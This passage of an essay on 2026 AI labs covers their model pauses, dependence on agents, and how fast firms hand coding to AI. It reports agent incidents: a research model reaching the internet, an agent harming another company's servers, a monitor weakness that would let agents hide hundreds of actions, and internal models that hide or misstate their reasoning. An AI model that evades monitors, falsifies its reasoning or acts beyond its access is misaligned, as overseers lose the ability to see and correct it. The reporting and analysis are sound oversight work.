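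When OpenAI announced the September pause, it also said that it expected to pause again as other issues emerged. Not every withdrawal followed an accident. OpenAI told reporters that its August measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The restrictions on Astra support this, because they were based on evidence about what the model might be able to do. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results. The lab therefore sometimes acted before anybody came to harm when it was making decisions about training or release.

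When the issue was what agents could do inside the lab, the lab acted after something had gone wrong. By then, OpenAI's long-running model had published the experiment, Hugging Face had lost control of production servers, Claude had queried Georgia's database, and the research model had reached the internet. This is partly unavoidable, because nobody can withdraw access over a fault that hasn't shown itself. Narayanan and Kapoor promised that failures would come early, in tasks where little was at stake, though not that every failure would be harmless. The incident with OpenAI's long-running model fits that well, but the Hugging Face incident doesn't, because the test was meant to be contained and it harmed another company.

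The labs also decided for themselves when it was safe to start again. OpenAI promised in September to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced the restart on October 23, more than three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risk, published a review of OpenAI's internal systems that they had carried out earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers said they hadn't verified this.

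The government showed little interest in the decision either. Condon quotes President Trump telling reporters, after a meeting with Xi Jinping that same week, that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". Three days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a former OpenAI board member, called for more visibility into how AI companies use their own systems internally (Forlini (2026), *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI's full account came a month later. That isn't slow for a technical investigation, but until then only OpenAI could judge whether its pauses were long enough.

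Most of the withdrawals covered one model or a few, and lasted days or weeks. A lab that suspends a model and then releases the next one has not necessarily reduced what its agents may do. Labs do seem to have limited their agents' reach for longer. OpenAI removed internet access from training and cut back standing privileges in its research environment, and Anthropic restricted web access. Neither company has announced that staff must again approve an agent's actions one by one, and in the middle of that same August, Anthropic was making auto mode the default for many of its customers. A lab can defend this combination, since limits on reach work whether or not anybody is paying attention, but it means the labs took back the authority that was easiest to do without.

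Holding back a release can even leave more authority inside the lab. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies. Some of those involved want to stop releasing the strongest models and keep them for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. Neither company has adopted either course as a general policy. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Mills's sources are anonymous, and frightened people are more likely to talk to a reporter. But the spokesperson's reasoning seems sound, since staff may run the model without customers' filters, on the same network as the next training run.

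### Dependence on agents

Labs have so far managed to withdraw agents for a week or two. Whether they could do it for a year, or for every agent at once, depends on what they would have left. Suppose that staff with agents work *a* times as fast as they would without any AI, and that after a withdrawal they can still work *b* times as fast. Each day of the withdrawal then loses

1 − *b*/*a*

of a normal day's progress. Take *a* as 2, roughly in line with the estimates for Anthropic, and an interruption of 11 days, like OpenAI's in September. The values of *b* are made up.

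| What staff have left | *b* | Progress lost in 11 days |
|---|---|---|
| The previous model | 1.8 | 1.1 days |
| No AI, with their old skills intact | 1 | 5.5 days |
| No AI, and a fifth slower than before they had agents | 0.8 | 6.6 days |

This helps explain why labs withdraw one model at a time. As long as the previous model is nearly as good and still available, a company that gives up the newest one loses about a day of progress, which it can readily accept. If it withdrew all its agents, it would lose five or six times as much. Judging by the table, the loss from withdrawing all agents also seems to grow without anyone deciding that it should. Going 11 days without agents lost one day of progress when they made people only 1.1 times as fast, but loses more than five when they make people twice as fast.

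The value of *b* probably falls as well, if staff lose practice at coding, as some at Anthropic fear, and stop taking failing experiments to colleagues, as some at OpenAI have. If agents have written most of a codebase and people have read it quickly, an engineer who has to maintain it without them must first learn a system that nobody at the lab fully knows, which takes time that wasn't needed before agents. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to rebuild slowly around a technology, which would give them time to notice what they were losing. But a lab that moves to automatic approval by default within a year, as Anthropic did, has not had much of that time.

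There is no direct evidence that dependence on an agent has stopped a lab from withdrawing it. If anything, the September pause is evidence against this, because OpenAI stopped running its most capable models with tools for 11 days and nobody reported that its research had come to a halt. But OpenAI did not publish how much work the pause interrupted or what its researchers used instead, which would help show how much it depended on those models.

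The evidence of dependence is better in one area, keeping agents under control. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments to find weaknesses. They found previously unknown software flaws, including one in a widely used compression tool, and OpenAI fixed them before resuming. So OpenAI relied on agents in deciding that it could trust its agents again. It may well have found more this way than a human team would have in 11 days. But a lab would find it hard to stop every capable agent in an emergency if some of them were doing the repairs.

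In August the company wrote that models would soon drive most of its security work, "including defending against other models", and called it crucial that its safeguards grow along with what models can do. Using models this way makes sense because agents work faster than people can watch them. But when the agents guarding the network come from the same family as the agents they guard against, a flaw found in one is a reason to suspect the others, and the lab would have to choose between leaving a suspect guard in place and having none. It would help to keep an older, better-understood model for the job before that happens.

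Detection may also get harder. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it, and labs rely heavily on reading that reasoning to know when to step in. A lab with a switch that works in 35 seconds could therefore see no good reason to use it. According to Exame, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to develop an alternative to reading the reasoning before their models pass an agreed limit.

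Before a model produces output, the system running it must get permission from Control Room, and if Control Room breaks down, every request fails until it recovers. OpenAI already applies this to research on its frontier models and planned to extend it to the rest within days. Refusing by default is the right design while the agents are doing research that can wait. If agents take over most of the security work and need the same permission, a breakdown would also shut off the lab's defences, giving its engineers a strong argument for an exception.

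## Whether labs delegate faster than other firms

Labs are an exception to Narayanan and Kapoor's account only if other organizations behave differently. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave their agents too much access and then took some of it back. An insurer or an airline might have done the same with fewer people watching. Most published figures cover how much code AI writes and how many firms use AI, and far fewer cover what agents may do without asking permission.

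### Shares of code and shares of firms

Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code rose from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code came out in February 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. Anthropic counts only lines that went into production and that it can trace to Claude. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the tracing has gaps and the remaining lines include code that ordinary programs generated. Some engineers say AI writes an even larger share of their own code. Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in January 2026 that he had written no code for over two months.

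AI generated more than a quarter of new code at Google in October 2024, according to Fortune (2024). The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* gives 50 percent for fall 2025 and 75 percent for April 2026. These figures cover the whole company, not just its AI lab, and most of its engineers presumably work on products such as search and maps rather than training models.

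Google took about a year to go from 25 to 50 percent and about half as long to go from 50 to 75. On the symmetrical S-shaped curve that economists often use to model the spread of a technology, those two climbs would take equal time. Google sped up partway, most likely because agents arrived that could write a whole change by themselves. Google's engineers use its own Gemini models, but by then other companies could buy similar agents.

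The usual figures for the wider economy count firms. The US Census Bureau put the share of American firms using AI at 18 percent in November 2025 and 22 percent in July 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's annual survey, in which respondents said whether their firms were only experimenting with agents, running pilots or "scaling" them.

| What the figure counts | Earlier | Later |
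|---|---|---|
| Merged lines of code that Anthropic can trace to Claude | low single digits, before February 2025 | over 80%, May 2026 |
| New code at Google that AI generates | over 25%, October 2024 | 75%, April 2026 |
| US firms that use AI | 18%, November 2025 | 22%, July 2026 |
| McKinsey respondents at firms with over $1 billion in revenue who say their firm is scaling agents | 27%, mid-2025 | 40%, mid-2026 |
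| The same, at smaller firms | 22%, mid-2025 | 22%, mid-2026 |

The share of firms using AI and the share of code written by AI can change almost independently, so this table doesn't show that labs moved many times faster than other firms. Suppose that 100 firms write equal amounts of code. If 20 of them let AI write everything and 80 refuse to use it, AI has reached 20 percent of firms and 20 percent of code. If all 100 use it for one line in fifty, it has reached every firm but only 2 percent of the code. At the start of 2025, Anthropic was roughly like the firms in the second case. A survey would already have counted it as a firm that uses AI, so nothing it has done since could have raised the measured share of firms using AI.

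The survey answers also depend on the wording. About two in ten McKinsey respondents said their organization was scaling software coding agents, but IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that only 10 percent in the same survey said theirs was scaling agents in software engineering.

### Software firms that are not labs

Ordinary software firms make a better comparison because their engineers do much the same work as a lab's, with tools they can buy from the labs. Shopify said in May 2026 that AI generated 50 percent of its code, according to Quartz, about half a year after Google reached that level. Fortune (2026) reported Airbnb's share as 60 percent in August. If Google's share rose steadily over the winter, it passed 60 percent around the turn of the year, which would put Airbnb no more than about eight months behind. The gap between individuals is smaller still. Cherny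 last wrote code by hand in November 2025 or earlier, and Fortune (2026) reported that Spotify's co-chief executive told investors the company's best developers had not written a line since December. These delays are rough, because companies may count AI-generated code differently and executives like to announce such figures on earnings calls.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses much better data, covering 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026 at a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a one-year goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes in. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use.

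It reached the target in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when she started using AI and kept rising as she used it more. He et al. compared developers with colleagues in the same months and estimated that AI multiplied output by about 1.5, so part of the doubling had other causes.

The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-created rose from almost nothing to about 90 percent, mostly within those ten months. Anthropic took about 15 months to make a similar climb. The units are closer than those in the table above but still differ, because a label applies to a whole pull request even if a person wrote part of it. He and colleagues also couldn't check how staff applied the labels, and they regard the company as close to a best case because it was keen on AI and set no budget for it. Still, the company kept up with Anthropic on this measure without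 training frontier models itself.

Labs may not have been ahead at the end of 2024. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognize AI-written functions in the public code of about 160,000 developers, and estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of Python functions in the United States. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, which covers the same study, puts the share at about a third by the end of 2024. The share at Anthropic was in the low single digits then.

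Anthropic's engineers are unlikely to have used AI only a tenth as much as other American programmers. The gap more likely comes from different ways of counting AI-written code. A classifier that looks at the style of code could recognize snippets that staff had pasted in from a chatbot, but a system that traces code back to Claude's own tools would probably have missed them. Part of Anthropic's steep rise may therefore be AI-written code that it previously could not count.

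### How much of the code becomes software

Firms outside the labs have increased the code they write much more than the software they release. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to compare each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. Developers who had adopted the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, made 180 percent more commits (recorded changes to code) and worked on 50 percent more projects, but released only 30 percent more software. New apps became more common in the big app stores, but their total share of use didn't grow.

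Demirer and colleagues explain this by the human work that remains at each later stage, such as reviewing changes and managing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and that human work. The elasticity measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other, and at zero it can't do so at all. For illustration, let *X* be the amount of code and *H* the human work that follows, both starting at 1 and counting equally. Finished output is then

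*Y* = (½*X*^(−3) + ½*H*^(−3))^(−1/3)

Tripling the code raises *Y* by 24 percent. Unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent, unless people also review and release more.

Labs' gains also shrink between the code and the finished product. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The comparison with other firms is loose because a software release and a better model are different kinds of output, but it gives no sign that labs avoid the human stages that slow other firms.

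Output is also the only measure on which AI can fairly be compared with older technologies. Electricity took about 40 years to show up in the productivity statistics, but that was a delay in results rather than in use, so it can't be compared with the share of code AI writes. A better match would be something like profit. In McKinsey's survey, 37 percent of respondents attributed some of their firm's operating profit to AI, about the same as a year earlier, although more of them were scaling it. He and colleagues draw a similar parallel with computers, which raised productivity in the 1970s to 1990s only where firms also reorganized their work. Judged by output, AI still looks like a normal technology in most firms, whatever share of the code it writes.

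### Who still reads the code

None of these figures measures authority directly. He and colleagues come closest, because they recorded who reviewed each change.

At the software company, the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The company had about 310 pull requests in April 2026 for every 100 in early 2025. If the human review shares apply to those totals, the number that people reviewed rose from 89 to about 211, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

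The share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote any comment also fell, from about 39 to 21 percent, while about half were approved without comment throughout. Toward the end, the company began to accept some changes with only an AI's approval. This extends authority to AI, since one program writes the change and another accepts it into the codebase without a person's involvement.

Some evidence suggests that the agents deserved the looser checks. The company reversed a slightly smaller share of its changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures can miss serious faults and incidents, and the agents' record doesn't seem to be why the company relaxed its checks. He and colleagues report that reviewers couldn't keep up and that the company routed work around them. When they compared changes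 by the same author in the same month, an AI-written change was about as likely as any other to get a human review. If reviewers had come to trust the agents in particular, they would have skipped the agents' changes more often.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found something similar in the open-source AI projects of 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80 percent of ordinary contributors' changes when there was no sign of AI, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower when there was. The gap disappeared when each contributor was given equal weight. A few very productive people can account for most of the unread code. For example, if nine people each submit 10 AI-written changes and reviewers read 80 percent of them, while a tenth person submits 100 and reviewers read 65 percent, then reviewers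 have read 72 percent of all the changes, but the average contributor's rate is 78.5 percent.

The pattern is stronger among 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, or nearly five per working day. People reviewed fewer than 30 percent of these accounts' changes by the end of the period, down from about 50 percent in early 2024, though the fall was smaller in projects that were active throughout. Bodkin and colleagues picked these accounts by volume, so some may run older kinds of automation. Reviewers also wrote less than half as many comments per thousand lines on all other contributors' code as they had in early 2024, whether or not the code showed signs of AI.

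The labs publish nothing as detailed about their own private code. Keegan reports in *75%* that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, says engineers approve all of the AI-generated code. But at the company in He and colleagues' study, half of the changes were approved without a comment, so approving a change may involve very little reading. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more, though other staff may be more careful. Bodkin and colleagues also say that no frontier lab has published figures on how well its staff understand what their agents produce.

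The McKinsey survey touches on parts of authority other than reviewing. Its "high performers" are the 6 percent of respondents who credit AI with at least 5 percent of their firm's operating profit. They were more likely than others to say that their firm had decided when a person must check a model's output, and much more likely to say that it was working to prevent unauthorized or unintended actions. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the firms that use AI most to put more effort into controlling it. However, only 92 respondents were high performers, and people whose AI projects have done well may give a flattering account of how they manage them.

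These answers don't show which logins the agents hold, whether they can change live systems, or whether the firm has ever cut their access. The labs' conduct on these points in 2026 is fairly well documented. In April, Google's chief executive wrote in *Cloud Next '26* (Pichai, 2026) that the question had changed from whether a company can build an agent to how it can manage thousands of them. He was introducing a product for managing agents, so he had a commercial reason to say so, but if he is right, many firms are now deciding what their agents may access, and nobody outside those firms can see the decisions.

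### Early adopters, easy work or a different kind of firm

Labs' lead in using AI has at least three possible explanations. Labs may be early adopters on a path that every firm will follow. Software work may be easy to hand to agents at any firm. Or labs may be fundamentally different from other firms, because they build the tools, get them first and use them to make the next ones. If labs are fundamentally different, other software firms should be far behind them. If the type of work explains the lead, other software firms should look much like labs, and other kinds of work should trail software even inside technology companies.

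Software firms seem to be months behind labs in letting AI write code, and He and colleagues' company may not have been behind at all. This makes it hard to argue that labs are a different kind of firm, at least in how quickly they adopt AI for coding. A delay of a month or two would be normal anyway, because labs' staff can use new models before outsiders can. Anthropic's staff, for example, got Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the first outside partners did.

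Anthropic's study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions supports the view that the work is easy to hand over. The sessions came from about 235,000 people, nearly all of whom must work outside the labs. On average, they made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and about 20 percent of the decisions about how to build it. Labs have also let agents decide how to do the work sooner than they have let them set its goals. People did not need to be programmers to hand over work. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 percent of the time and everyone else 29 percent, though Anthropic inferred both occupation and success from the transcripts.

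But some companies' software is harder to hand over to AI. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by about 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, output rose by about 12 percent, too little to distinguish from chance. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so nearly all of its code is recent. A bank with 30-year-old programs might delegate slowly even if its managers were as eager as Anthropic's. Google is a counterexample, since it has plenty of old code and still reports 75 percent, but it also has far more engineers to work on the problem.

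In McKinsey's survey, 10 percent of respondents said that their firm was scaling agents in software engineering, compared with 3 percent in manufacturing and slightly higher shares in IT and knowledge management. The software engineering figure is low partly because many of the firms surveyed write little software.

Labs do stand out in how much they spend on agents. One in five McKinsey respondents said that operating costs had limited their firm's use of AI, and high performers were about three times as likely as others to have met such limits with coding agents. The company in He and colleagues' study set no limit, and its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at public prices. Over 21 working days, that is about $12,600, nearly 15 times the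 other company's April figure. The real gap is probably smaller, because OpenAI doesn't pay public prices and the figures are four months apart. Still, each person at the lab seems to have many more agents to oversee.

Cherny treats the difference between labs and other firms as a matter of timing. According to Bodkin and colleagues, he has published a scale called "Steps of AI Adoption" and places Anthropic on step 3, where people intervene only when something goes wrong. On step 4, Claude starts most of the agents. Cherny helps sell the product that would move other companies up this scale, so he has an interest in presenting it as everyone's future. But the company in the paper by He and colleagues had already begun moving up the scale when it let an AI approve changes.

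This company's practice is a problem for both sides of the argument. Critics who call labs the exception assume that ordinary firms wait for a track record, but this company stopped having people review about a third of its changes because there were too many. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that customer-support software is a sensible place to relax review, since the company can usually reverse a bad change the same day. But Bodkin and colleagues point out that a flaw in the code that trains a model can end up in the model, where it may be impossible to detect and can require expensive retraining to remove. If firms delegated more slowly where mistakes are harder to fix, labs would be handing over their work more slowly than this company, and on the available figures they are not. Labs may still be slower to delegate the code that trains their models than other work, but Anthropic's 80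 percent and Google's 75 percent combine the two.
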